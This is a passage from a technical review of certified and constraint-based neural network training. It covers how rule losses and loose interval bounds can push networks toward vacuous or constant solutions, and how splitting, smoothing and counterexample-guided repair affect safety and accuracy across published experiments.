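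The method also replaces the fixed penalty weight with one estimated from the average violation during training. The comparison changes both this weight and the dual variables, so the gain can't be credited to the dual variables alone. On a harder task, reading handwritten formulas under the rule that two operators can't be adjacent, the advantage over DL2 was smaller: 65.1% against 62.9% with 2% of the training data labelled, and 79.5% against 79.3% with 5%.

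Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when their target distribution, which is concentrated entirely on zero violation for every formula, is effective, and that their method depends on the quality of hand-written rules. Their convergence theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point, where the gradient is small, and a network that satisfies a rule by never meeting its condition can also be at such a point.

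### Other attempts to close the shortcut

One way to stop a network from satisfying a rule by never meeting its condition is to fix the condition in advance. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (Yang, Lee and Park, 2022) trains a network to read two digits when only their sum is known. One rule is "if the sum is 1, the digits are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0". The sum comes from the label and the network can't alter it, so training can only change how the network reads the digits. This doesn't help with the digit 6, where no label gives the right answer for the rotated image.

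Some losses still in use let a classifier satisfy a rule by lowering the probability of its condition. *NASP-T* (2025) describes a classifier for aviation safety reports with rules such as "if engine failure then emergency landing". Its rule loss is the Łukasiewicz form, max(0, p − q), where p is the probability of the condition and q that of the consequence. If the classifier gives engine failure a probability of 0.9 and emergency landing 0.5, lowering engine failure to 0.5 removes the violation just as well as raising emergency landing to 0.9. Only the ordinary loss on the labels discourages lowering the probability of an engine failure that did occur.

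Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, return to the digit-6 task with a method that encodes all the rules in one matrix and ties each network output to one logical statement. They report that this significantly reduces vacuous satisfaction compared with methods based on soft probabilities. For the digit-6 rule, however, their violation formula is again max(0, p − q), so training pushes the condition's probability down as strongly as it pushes the conclusion's up. This is better balanced than p(1 − q) but still implication-biased in He and colleagues' sense.

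Making the conclusion true isn't always enough either. Takemura and Inoue also use a task in which the network sees only the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 still gets every sum right, because it reads 2 + 3 as 3 + 2 and 2 + 4 as 3 + 3. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules allows only the intended reading is coNP-complete. A wrong reading is quick to verify once found, but there is no known efficient way to rule out all of them in general.

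### What a sound bound would certify

None of these losses proves anything about a region, because training computes them only at sampled points, and the satisfaction rates are measured only on test images. Flinkow and colleagues train on the worst violation their search finds, but even they write that loss-based methods give almost no formal guarantees, and they leave certified training to future work.

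Suppose that training used sound bounds instead. Let p̄ be an upper bound on p over a region and q̲ a lower bound on q. Then p(1 − q) is never more than

p̄(1 − q̲)

anywhere in the region. If this is zero, the rule holds throughout. But it is zero whenever p̄ = 0, so a network that never meets the condition passes, and the proof is correct. The gradient has the same form as before. If p lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and q between 0 and 0.2, the pull to lower p̄ is 1 and the pull to raise q̲ is 0.4. A sound bound would certify the shortcut, not remove it.

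The bound is also stricter than the rule. A network can satisfy the rule by making the condition false in one part of the region and the conclusion true in another. Like the bound on Ignore's lead over Report, this one combines extremes from different inputs, so it can't reach zero for such a network unless the proof divides the region. Without that division, training has to make the condition false everywhere or the conclusion true everywhere, and a constant output can do the first.

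A second property could remove the shortcut. If some images are known to meet the condition, training can require a high p throughout a small ball around each of them. Making the condition false there would violate the second property, so the network could satisfy both properties only by making the conclusion true. For the digit 6, this means labelling some rotated sixes as nines, so the rule would save less labelling than intended.

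## Why loose proofs push training towards constant outputs

Training starts from a network whose outputs vary with the input, so constant solutions matter only if something moves the weights towards them. Interval bounds can do this because their width depends on the size of the weights and falls to zero when the last layer's weights are zero. Training can therefore lower the safety loss by making the network less sensitive to its input.

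### How interval widths grow

An interval has a centre and a half-width. When a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds biases b, the centre c becomes Wc + b and the half-width r becomes

|W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the Report/Ignore network, v has a half-width of 2.5 and θ a half-width of 1, so p₂ = v − θ has a half-width of 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. The minus sign moves the centre but doesn't narrow the interval. ReLU can narrow an interval by cutting off its negative part, and it never widens one.

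For two layers without ReLU, the interval method gives a half-width of |W₂||W₁|r, while the true half-width is |W₂W₁|r. The interval half-width can be larger because the method takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so weights of opposite sign can't cancel. Lin, Ivanov and colleagues give a small example in *T4V* with two inputs between −0.01 and 0.01. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the second multiplies these by 5 and −3 and adds the results. The output is −4(x₁ + x₂), which lies between −0.08 and 0.08, but the interval method gives −0.28 to 0.28.

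Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define tightness as the true half-width divided by the interval half-width, which is 0.29 in this example. They prove that in linear networks with random starting weights, tightness falls with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth. A two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons has a tightness of about 0.056, so the interval is about 18 times the true width.

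The intervals also grow in absolute terms. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculate that under a common way of choosing the starting weights, a layer with n inputs per neuron multiplies the average interval width by √n/4. For n = 1,024 the factor is 8, so five such layers would multiply the width by 32,768. The largest layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs per neuron and a factor of 45.

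Mao and colleagues point out that dividing all the weights of a linear network by ten doesn't change its tightness, because the true range and the interval shrink by the same factor. But it does narrow the interval, which the safety loss depends on.

### Certifiable networks are a subset of safe ones

Whether a sound bound can certify a safe network depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives an example of two ReLU networks that compute the same function, whose values always lie between 0 and 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, interval analysis bounds the output within [0, 1] for one network and [0, 1.5] for the other. Both networks satisfy a requirement that outputs be at most 1.25, but interval analysis can certify this only for the first.

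If a constant output lies in every allowed set, some network that produces it can always be certified, because setting the last layer's weights to zero makes the final bounds exact, however loose the earlier bounds are.

Nearly constant networks can also be certified. Suppose that Report's bias exceeds Ignore's by 1 and that ten hidden neurons have interval bounds of [0, 100]. Report is certain to score higher if each neuron changes the difference between the two scores by less than 0.001 per unit of activation. With bounds of [0, 1,000], the limit would be 0.0001. The wider a network's hidden intervals are, the closer to constant it must be to be certified this way.

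### A shrinking margin lowers the loss without proving anything

In a classifier with two classes, the margin is the correct class's score minus the other score. If the margin for one example is 1 at the original input and stays between 0.4 and 1.6 over the whole region, the network is robust there. Interval bounds ten times as wide would put the margin between −5 and 7.

Certified training for classifiers usually applies cross-entropy to the lower bound m on the margin, which gives a loss of

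ln(1 + e^(−m)).

This safety loss never quite reaches zero. With two classes, the example is certified when the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69. At m = −5, the loss is ln(1 + e⁵) = 5.01.

The last layer in this example has no biases, so multiplying its weights by a number s between 0 and 1 shrinks the true range and the interval bounds by the same factor.

| Scale s | Interval lower bound | Loss from the interval bound | True lowest margin | Loss from the true lowest margin |
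|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 5.01 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.58 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

With the interval bound, shrinking the outputs keeps lowering the loss until s reaches zero. With the true worst case, shrinking them raises the loss, so training would increase the weights instead. The interval bound proves nothing as s shrinks, because it starts negative and multiplying it by a positive s keeps it negative. The classifier's answers also stay the same until s reaches zero, so ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

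At s = 0 the scores tie. If the last layer has biases, they alone determine the prediction for every input, and minimising cross-entropy shifts them towards the more common class. With a 70/30 split between the classes, the constant score difference that minimises the loss is ln(7/3), or 0.85, which gives an average loss of 0.61. The path ends at the constant baseline, with 70% of the examples certified.

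This can also happen with exact bounds, because a true worst-case margin of −5 would give the same loss and slope. Loose bounds extend the problem to examples on which the network is already robust.

The distance-based loss for Report and Ignore falls in proportion to the last layer's weights, from 8.40 to zero, so it doesn't even have the floor of 0.69.

### When the pull towards zero reverses

The average loss over a training set is a convex function of s, and its slope at s = 0 is minus half the average lower bound at s = 1. If that average lower bound is negative, no positive s gives a lower loss than s = 0.

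This can be true even when most examples are certified. Suppose nine examples have a lower bound of 0.5 and the tenth has −5. The network is certified on 90% of them, but the average bound is −0.05. The average loss is 0.93, and shrinking all the outputs to zero reduces it to 0.69. The loss on a certified example is at most 0.69, while the loss on an uncertified example grows without limit as its bound falls.

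Gradient descent can change more than the overall scale. In the example from *T4V*, replacing the second layer's weights of 5 and −3 with −4 and 0 leaves the function unchanged and makes the interval bounds exact. Training can therefore lower the same loss by tightening the bounds, separating the classes better, or shrinking the outputs.

The effect of a single weight helps to explain why shrinking is often the easiest of these. If a hidden neuron has an interval with centre c and half-width r, and a weight w connects it to the score difference between two classes, its contribution to the bounded margin is wc − |w|r for one class and −wc − |w|r for the other. The terms in c partly cancel across the training set, but the term in r lowers the bound on every example. With two equally common classes, a weight that starts near zero in a nearly constant network will grow only if half the difference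 between the class averages of c is larger than the average r.

Narrower intervals can therefore reverse the pull towards constant outputs. If the half-width of 6 in the example is proportional to the radius of the region, one tenth of the radius gives a half-width of 0.6 and a lower bound of 0.4. Because this bound is positive, larger weights lower the loss. This is why some training schedules begin with a small region, and why some starting weights are chosen to keep the intervals narrow. An accuracy loss also opposes the shrinking of the weights, because it uses the margin at the original input, which is 1.

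Some collapses are harder to reverse. A ReLU neuron whose upper limit is zero or below outputs exactly zero throughout the region, so its interval has no width. Shi and colleagues found that interval training pushes neurons into this inactive state because inactive neurons tighten the bounds. If every neuron in a layer is inactive on all the training regions, the output is constant there and no gradient reaches that layer or the ones before it, so reducing the radius later wouldn't help. Shi and colleagues report that without a long warmup, training can diverge or get stuck at a degenerate solution.

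### Collapse under deliberately loosened bounds

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) came close to testing this mechanism directly. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with interval bounds that they deliberately loosened, lowering the lower limit and raising the upper limit by ω before each ReLU. Another version loosened the limits by at most ω, but the amount jumped repeatedly as the limits changed, which made the loss discontinuous. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs, for the continuous version and the discontinuous version with the most frequent jumps.

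| ω | Continuous | With jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| 0.5 | 82.0 | 81.9 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
| 1.5 | 77.3 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 45.4 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 11.3 |

The 11.3% entries have a standard deviation of 0.0, so all the runs ended at the same figure, which Jovanović and colleagues call trivial. It matches the score of a network that always answers 1, the most common digit, which appears in 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images.

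The continuous version supports the explanation based on looseness, as its certified accuracy falls steadily almost to zero. The other version has tighter bounds for the same ω, yet at ω = 1.5 it collapsed in every run, while the continuous version reached 77.3%. A loss that is hard to optimise can therefore also lead to collapse.

Ordinary interval training usually stops well short of constant outputs. Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on CIFAR-10 with the same four-layer architecture. PGD trains on the worst inputs that a gradient-based search finds, and COLT uses bounds tighter than intervals. IBP-R adds interval bounds as a weak extra term, SABR computes intervals over a small part of each region, and IBP uses the whole region. The accuracy figures for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications. Mao and colleagues give no certified accuracy for PGD.

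| Method | Radius | Accuracy (%) | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2 | 0.001 | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3 | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
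| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

Even the least accurate network scores far above the 10% that a constant output would achieve. Interval training made the bounds nearly exact, as Gowal and colleagues had also observed, but accuracy fell as the bounds tightened. Part of the reason is that exact bounds restrict which functions a network can compute. Mao and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, exact interval bounds leave the signs of only 2d − 1 of the d² input-output relationships free. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the signs of 19 relationships determine the signs of the other 81.

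At the smaller radius, this restriction seems to go further than robustness requires, because IBP has lower accuracy and lower certified accuracy than COLT, IBP-R and SABR. At the larger radius, IBP's certified accuracy is about four percentage points higher than COLT's, but its accuracy is nine and a half points lower. That trade-off could be reasonable for some uses, and it is different from collapse.

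### Accurate networks that intervals can certify

If interval bounds could certify only constant or nearly constant networks, better optimisation wouldn't help. Baader and colleagues prove that this isn't so. Take a continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance δ > 0. Then some ReLU network has the property that for every box of inputs in the set, if f ranges from l to u on the box, the interval bounds on the network's output lie within

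[l − δ, u + δ].

For a box containing a single point, this means the network's output differs from f by at most δ. Suppose f gives Report's lead over Ignore, chooses the right answer everywhere it matters, and is at least 0.1 throughout the property's region. With δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that some network has interval bounds that prove a lead of at least 0.05 there. Looseness therefore doesn't force a collapse if a good safe function exists and the network can be as large as necessary.

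The theorem doesn't give a practical way to find such a network. The proof slices the function into thin horizontal layers and builds each from small bumps placed on a grid. A grid with ten cells along each input has 100,000 cells for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 10³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. Baader and colleagues leave open how large the network must be and how hard it is to find by training. They conclude that when training fails to find a certifiable network as good as an existing one, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

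*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result from ReLU to a broad class of activation functions. However, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reports that the same work also shows that translating an arbitrary network into a form suitable for interval analysis is NP-hard.

### What intervals cannot certify

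Mirman and colleagues prove a limit that seems at first to contradict the approximation theorem. Their data are three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the network's output must be negative, positive and negative. The output must also keep the correct sign at every distance less than 1 (half the gap between neighbours) from each point. Interval analysis cannot prove this for all those distances with any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape.

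In the proof, the output must be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it is zero at −1, and likewise at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, interval analysis of some interval strictly between them gives bounds that include that output. The bounds for some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore contain zero, so they can't prove that the output is positive there.

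The two theorems are compatible because a certifiable network exists for any given distance below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.999, but no single network works for all these distances at once. Mirman and colleagues say their result helps explain the gap between certified accuracy of about 60% and ordinary accuracy above 95% on CIFAR-10. It does so only weakly, because the benchmark uses a fixed radius, and the approximation theorem applies as long as balls with different labels don't touch at that radius.

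The limit does not favour a constant output either, since a constant output gets at least one of the three points wrong. The limit does not apply to label-free properties that a constant output satisfies.

Their other result is closer to practice because it fixes the architecture. Points with alternating labels are spaced 2 apart, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point and keep that sign up to a distance α. With a single hidden layer, interval analysis can't certify all the points once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of them, however many neurons the layer has. For α = 0.5, this means nine points. Mirman and colleagues construct a single-hidden-layer network that is robust on all nine, but interval analysis can't prove its robustness.

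A network that always gives the same answer is certified on five of those nine points. The theorem shows that a restricted architecture can exclude the accurate certifiable networks while keeping the constant ones, in which case even a better optimiser couldn't find a network certified on all nine points. It doesn't imply that five is the maximum for a single-layer network.

### Why tighter proofs can train worse

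Tighter bounds would reduce the number of robust examples with negative bounded margins, but Jovanović and colleagues found that training with them can lower certified accuracy in practice. They also prove that a strictly tighter method would never do so with a perfect optimiser.

They trained the same MNIST network with interval bounds and with four tighter methods, which use linear limits to track how neurons depend on one another. The table's tightness score is based on how many examples each method certifies on a fixed, normally trained network as the radius grows. A higher score means tighter bounds.

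| Method | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2 |

The comparison between hBox and IBP is the clearest, because hBox is provably tighter on every network. Since hBox can certify any network that IBP can, its lower result must come from the optimisation.

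Jovanović and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss. In a minimal example, one neuron computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1. CROWN uses one of two linear lower limits for the ReLU and switches between them at w = 0. Its lower bound on the output is 1 when w is just below zero but drops to w when w is just above. At w = 0.01 the bound is 0.01, and following the gradient to improve it raises w. Lowering w to just below zero would return the bound to 1, but the gradient doesn't reflect the jump.

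Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. If only the first layer's weights change, along a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear, while CROWN and DeepZ bounds are ratios of polynomials. For three layers of 100 neurons, Jovanović and colleagues estimate a degree of at most 60,000. The actual degree may be lower, but the estimate is consistent with their observation that training with these bounds gets stuck in poor local optima.

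None of the five networks in the table collapsed, and even the worst is far above 11.3%, so the paradox isn't a case of constant outputs. It does show that simply substituting tighter bounds can't remove the pull towards zero, since the new loss may be harder to optimise for other reasons.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by changing the loss surface while keeping the bounds. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to those weights, and proved that this removes the jumps. Training with ordinary gradients gave 91.23% certified accuracy with interval bounds and 90.04% with DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. A gradient-based version of the smoothing raised the DeepPoly result to 91.88% but lowered the result for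 interval bounds, whose loss was already smooth, to 90.46%. The amount of smoothing matters. In a test on one small network, random changes with a standard deviation of 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, but a standard deviation ten times as large flattened the loss almost completely.

This is good evidence that smoothness explains much of the paradox, but weaker evidence that tight bounds are now the better choice. The smoothed DeepPoly network leads ordinary interval training by only 0.65 percentage points, and a difference of this size could disappear with better tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the published settings of many certified training methods were substantially under-tuned. They also report that the best methods still rely on interval bounds. The two strongest in their comparison, SABR and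 MTL-IBP, limit the effect of the bounds' looseness. SABR computes intervals over a smaller box, and MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with the loss at the worst input found by a search.

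## Adding an accuracy loss to the safety loss

When a constant network satisfies the property, the safety loss alone does not favour a useful network over it. Adding an accuracy loss does, because a constant network gets many of the labelled examples wrong. In the penalty objective, accuracy loss + λ · safety loss, the weight λ sets how much accuracy can be lost in exchange for a given reduction in violation.

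### The weight at which a constant network wins

The numbers in the table are invented. The second and third rows describe the same accurate network under two proof methods, neither of which can certify it. The constant network's accuracy loss of 0.693 is ln 2, the cross-entropy of a network that always gives each of two answers a probability of one half.

| Network | Accuracy loss | Safety loss | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 5 | Total at λ = 50 |
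|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Accurate, loose bound | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 10.05 |
| Accurate, tighter bound | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Useful and certifiable | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose that the only choices are the constant and the accurate network with the loose bound. The constant has the lower total once 0.05 + 0.2λ exceeds 0.693, which happens when λ is above about 3.2. In general, the threshold is

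λ* = (constant's accuracy loss − accurate network's accuracy loss) / accurate network's safety loss.

If a tighter bound cuts the safety loss from 0.2 to 0.02 without changing the network's outputs, the threshold for λ rises to about 32. With a λ of 5 or 10, the constant then no longer has the lower total loss.

The threshold also depends on how common each answer is. If one answer is right for 95% of the examples and the property always permits it, the best constant output has an accuracy loss of 0.199, and the threshold with the loose bound falls to 0.74. In the driving example, the common answer is Ignore, which the property forbids in some places. The best constant output with zero safety loss therefore gives both answers the same score, and its accuracy loss is again 0.693.

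When the useful, certifiable network is included in the comparison, the constant is never optimal, because the useful network's total loss is 0.30 for every λ. With the loose bound, the accurate network has the lowest total loss when λ is below 1.25, and the useful one has the lowest above that. If training still ends at a constant, the optimiser has failed to minimise the objective. Baader and colleagues' theorem implies that a useful, certifiable network exists whenever a good safe function does, provided the architecture is large enough.

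Gradient descent can miss the useful network because it only follows the slope at the current weights. Suppose the best step away from a tie lowers the accuracy loss by 0.3 for every 0.1 it adds to the safety loss. The total then falls only if λ is below 3. At λ = 5, training stays at the tie, although the useful network's total is 0.393 lower. This is one reason to start with a small λ or small regions and increase them during training. A constant output with a clear margin is easier to leave because small changes keep a distance-based safety loss at zero, so only the accuracy loss affects the step.

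### Choosing the weight by trial

In *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018) used a weighted sum of this kind to train a network to steer a simulated racing car. One part of the network learned from recorded driving. Another learned two rules, one for each edge of the track, which require the car to steer back towards the middle when it is close to that edge. For a car travelling parallel to the track, the two rules require steering angles of opposite sign, so no constant angle satisfies both.

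They varied λ and measured the steering error and a "danger" score, which adds up how far the predicted steering breaks the rules. On the easier of their two datasets, raising λ at first reduced both measures for the part that learned from driving. When λ was too high, training got worse, especially for the part that learned the rules. So a large weight can do harm even where a constant output isn't an option. The method checks the rules only at recorded driving states and treats a rule as satisfied if its condition never occurs in the data.

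For a second method, Ghosh and colleagues suggest finding λ by grid search, training with several values and keeping the best. The search may show an abrupt change instead of the expected gradual trade-off. If we add a network with an accuracy loss of 0.20 and a safety loss of 0.1 to the invented table, its total at λ = 1.25 is 0.325, while the accurate and useful networks both have 0.30. At any other λ, one of those two also beats it. The optimum therefore jumps from a safety loss of 0.2 to zero as λ rises past 1.25.

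Whether training can remove violations entirely also depends on the shape of the safety loss. Suppose that allowing a small violation v lowers the accuracy loss by 0.5v. With a penalty of λv, the total loss is lowest at v = 0 once λ exceeds 0.5. With a penalty of λv², it is lowest at v = 0.25/λ, which is 0.025 at λ = 10 and never reaches zero. Ghosh and colleagues square the violations of their steering rules. They advise a very high λ when the rules must hold strictly, but even that can leave a small violation. Lin and colleagues penalize the distance from the allowed set without squaring it, so a finite weight can be enough to remove the violation.

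### How ART combines the losses

ART, the algorithm of Lin and colleagues, uses a plain sum with λ = 1. It starts with the properties' input regions and a set of labelled examples, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute a sound bound and a safety loss for each region, and the accuracy loss on the examples.
2. Return the network if the safety loss is zero in every region and the accuracy loss is no higher than a preset limit.
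3. Otherwise, add all the losses and take a gradient step on the weights.
4. Cut the k regions with the largest safety losses in half.

ART multiplies the region's width along each input by the slope of the safety loss with respect to that input, then cuts the region along the input with the largest product. The proof stays valid because the pieces together cover the original region.

λ is always 1, but the balance between the two goals changes as regions are cut, because the safety loss is a sum over regions. In the Report/Ignore example, the uncut rectangle has a safety loss of 11.875/√2, or 8.40. After a cut into quarters, the largest possible leads of Ignore are 3.125, 5.375, 6.875 and 9.125. Each of these bounds is tighter than the original 11.875, but their sum divided by √2 is 17.3, so the cut roughly doubles the safety loss relative to the accuracy loss.

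Whether splitting favours a constant solution depends on whether the accurate network's safety loss comes from slack or from real violations. If the accurate network in the invented table is safe by some margin, its safety loss of 0.2 is all slack, so enough cuts reduce it to zero, and then no λ makes the constant better. If the network instead violates the property by 0.2 in each of four pieces, the cuts raise its total at λ = 1 from 0.25 to 0.85, which is worse than the constant's 0.693. Splitting therefore favours accurate networks that are safe and penalises unsafe ones more heavily, and it can make the constant optimal if no useful safe network is attainable.

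The accuracy limit in step 2 helps prevent the procedure from returning a collapsed network. With a limit of 0.4, the useful network in the invented table passes and the constant fails. However, a constant that is right for 95% of the examples would also pass, since its loss is 0.199. The limit must therefore be lower than the loss of the best safe constant, which is easy to calculate from the class shares. Lin and colleagues give no value for the limit when they describe their experiments.

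The limit doesn't affect the gradient, so it can't move a network away from a constant output. It only makes the algorithm continue, and in the experiments training stopped after at most 100 passes anyway. A run that ends without meeting the limit can at least be recognized as a failure.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) still uses splitting, in a related method for showing that a dynamical system stays out of unsafe states. Here too, zero training loss certifies safety, but training may not reach it. When it doesn't, the method divides the state space more finely and adds samples, which makes certification more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

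### What splitting achieved

Lin and colleagues tested ART on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, of which 36 violated at least one property. They used DeepPoly bounds, which are tighter than interval bounds, and split the regions into up to 5,000 pieces before the first weight update. Accuracy again means agreement with the original networks.

| Original networks | Splitting | Certified (%) | Lowest accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
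|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | Yes | 100 | 90.38 | 96.10 | 98.70 |
| 36 unsafe | No | 94.44 | 87.88 | 94.45 | 98.22 |
| 9 safe | Yes | 100 | 93.82 | 96.25 | 99.92 |
| 9 safe | No | 88.89 | 86.32 | 94.29 | 99.92 |

Lin and colleagues included the nine safe networks because the unsafe ones can supply unsafe labels. Each of the nine is already safe and agrees with itself on every test point, so a perfect solution exists. Yet ART returned networks that agree with the originals on only 96.25% of the points on average. The average for the unsafe networks is just 0.15 percentage points lower, so removing real violations seems to have reduced accuracy very little. This again suggests that the training procedure is the main reason accuracy fell.

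Splitting made a larger difference on the vehicle collision benchmark. The original network was certified on 328 of the 500 properties and had 99.87% accuracy. ART certified 481 properties at 96.83% accuracy with splitting, but only 420 at 86.3% without it. Splitting improved both measures, even though it also gave the safety loss more weight. A change in the trade-off between safety and accuracy alone should have improved one and worsened the other. This is the best evidence in these experiments that loose bounds can reduce accuracy without improving safety.

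The result without splitting might even be a collapse. Each property covers the surroundings of one data point, so a collapsed network would have similar percentages for certified properties and accuracy. Here they are 84.0% (420 out of 500) and 86.3%, though this closeness could easily be a coincidence. Comparing both figures with the share of each answer in the data would test whether the network collapsed.

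### Penalising counterexamples

Counterexample-guided training penalises the network's actual output at counterexamples, which are inputs where the network violates the property, rather than a bound over a whole region. A verifier then checks the whole region, and training resumes if it finds another violation.

The main advantage is that slack in the bounds no longer adds to the loss, which removes one reason for training to move towards a constant. If the accurate network in the invented table is safe, it has no counterexamples and its total is 0.05 for every λ, so the constant never has a lower total. But a constant that satisfies the property also has no counterexamples, and the verifier will accept it, so only the accuracy loss penalizes it.

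Lin and colleagues compared ART with this approach on eight ACAS Xu networks that together cover all ten properties. One version trained on 5,000 points sampled from the properties' regions. Another trained on counterexamples from the verifier ReluVal, and they stopped it after 20 passes because it was no longer improving. Both versions also used the original training points. Most of the networks still violated their properties, and some lost a lot of accuracy. Lin and colleagues conclude that it is harder to train safe networks with counterexamples than with bounds. Later results suggest that the details of the procedure matter at least as much as the choice between the two.

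*SpecRepair*, by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, gives each counterexample its own penalty weight, which starts at 1 and is updated after each round of training. A fast but incomplete search finds the counterexamples, and a verifier usually runs only once, at the end. Adjustable weights remove the need to guess a single λ, but they can still cross the threshold for a constant network. If a weight doubled after each failed round, it would exceed 3.2 after two rounds. This would be dangerous only if training could not reach a useful safe network.

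Bauer-Marquart and colleagues claim that their method doesn't harm accuracy. The median agreement of 99.5% for successful repairs supports this claim, although the repair with 14.5% agreement is an exception. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, test such claims better in their 34 repairs of property 2. They compare each repaired network with its original on a grid of more than 24 million inputs, far denser than a random sample of 5,000 points, after removing those at which the original is unsafe. Correcting a violation therefore doesn't lower a repair's measured accuracy.

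### Adding corrected examples to the data

Counterexamples can also become ordinary training examples once they have correct labels. The number of added examples then serves the same purpose as λ, because ten copies of an example contribute ten times as much to the loss as one.

*Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) compares this method with a penalty on bounds. The network predicts where a database stores a record, and the property requires every prediction to be within a fixed distance of the true position. The same architecture passed verification after 4 hours with corrected counterexamples, but had not passed after 24 hours with the penalty on bounds. This is a single comparison, and the property is unusually favorable because the database supplies the right answer for every counterexample. The property also rules out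 a network that predicts the same position for every record, since one position can't be close to all the true ones.

Wei and colleagues report results for four other tasks. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on inputs taken from the specifications.

| Task | Test accuracy, ordinary (%) | Test accuracy, verified (%) | Specification inputs, ordinary (%) | Specification inputs, verified (%) |
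|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of objects in memory | 86.0 | 87.6 | 23.2 | 100 |
| Number of rows a query returns | 88.9 | 88.0 | 1.6 | 100 |
| Fast or slow storage request | 96.1 | 97.7 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Membership of a set | 99.9 | 99.5 | 4.7 | 78.6 |

Test accuracy hardly changes, and it rises in two cases. But the storage result needs a comparison with the constant baseline. The safety property there is monotonicity, which means that a longer queue must not make the network predict a faster response. A network that always answers "fast" satisfies this property, so the 97.7% accuracy is evidence of useful predictions only if fewer than 97.7% of the test requests are fast.

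For a property that permits several answers, the method has to choose a label. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), choose the permitted output closest to what the network already gives. If the output y violates the property, they find the changes s₁, …, sₘ to its m scores that minimise

s₁² + … + sₘ²

among all the changes that satisfy the property. They then add the corrected example and some permitted variations of it to the data, and train a new network from random weights.

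This approach was tested on a household robot whose network receives 28 facts about a room and scores how appropriate each of eight actions would be. One property requires mopping to have the lowest score whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. The other requires the score for mopping near a person to be no higher than the score for mopping near an animal, whatever else is in the room. Every run ended with a certified network.

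For the child property, the mean squared error on the test set was between 0.059 and 0.066 before certification and between 0.061 and 0.067 afterwards. Zavatteri and colleagues conclude that certification had little effect. For the other property, the worst run raised the error from 0.060 to 0.161. That run took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours. It added 118,480 corrective examples to an original training set of 8,840, a ratio of about 13 to 1, which amounts to a very large λ.

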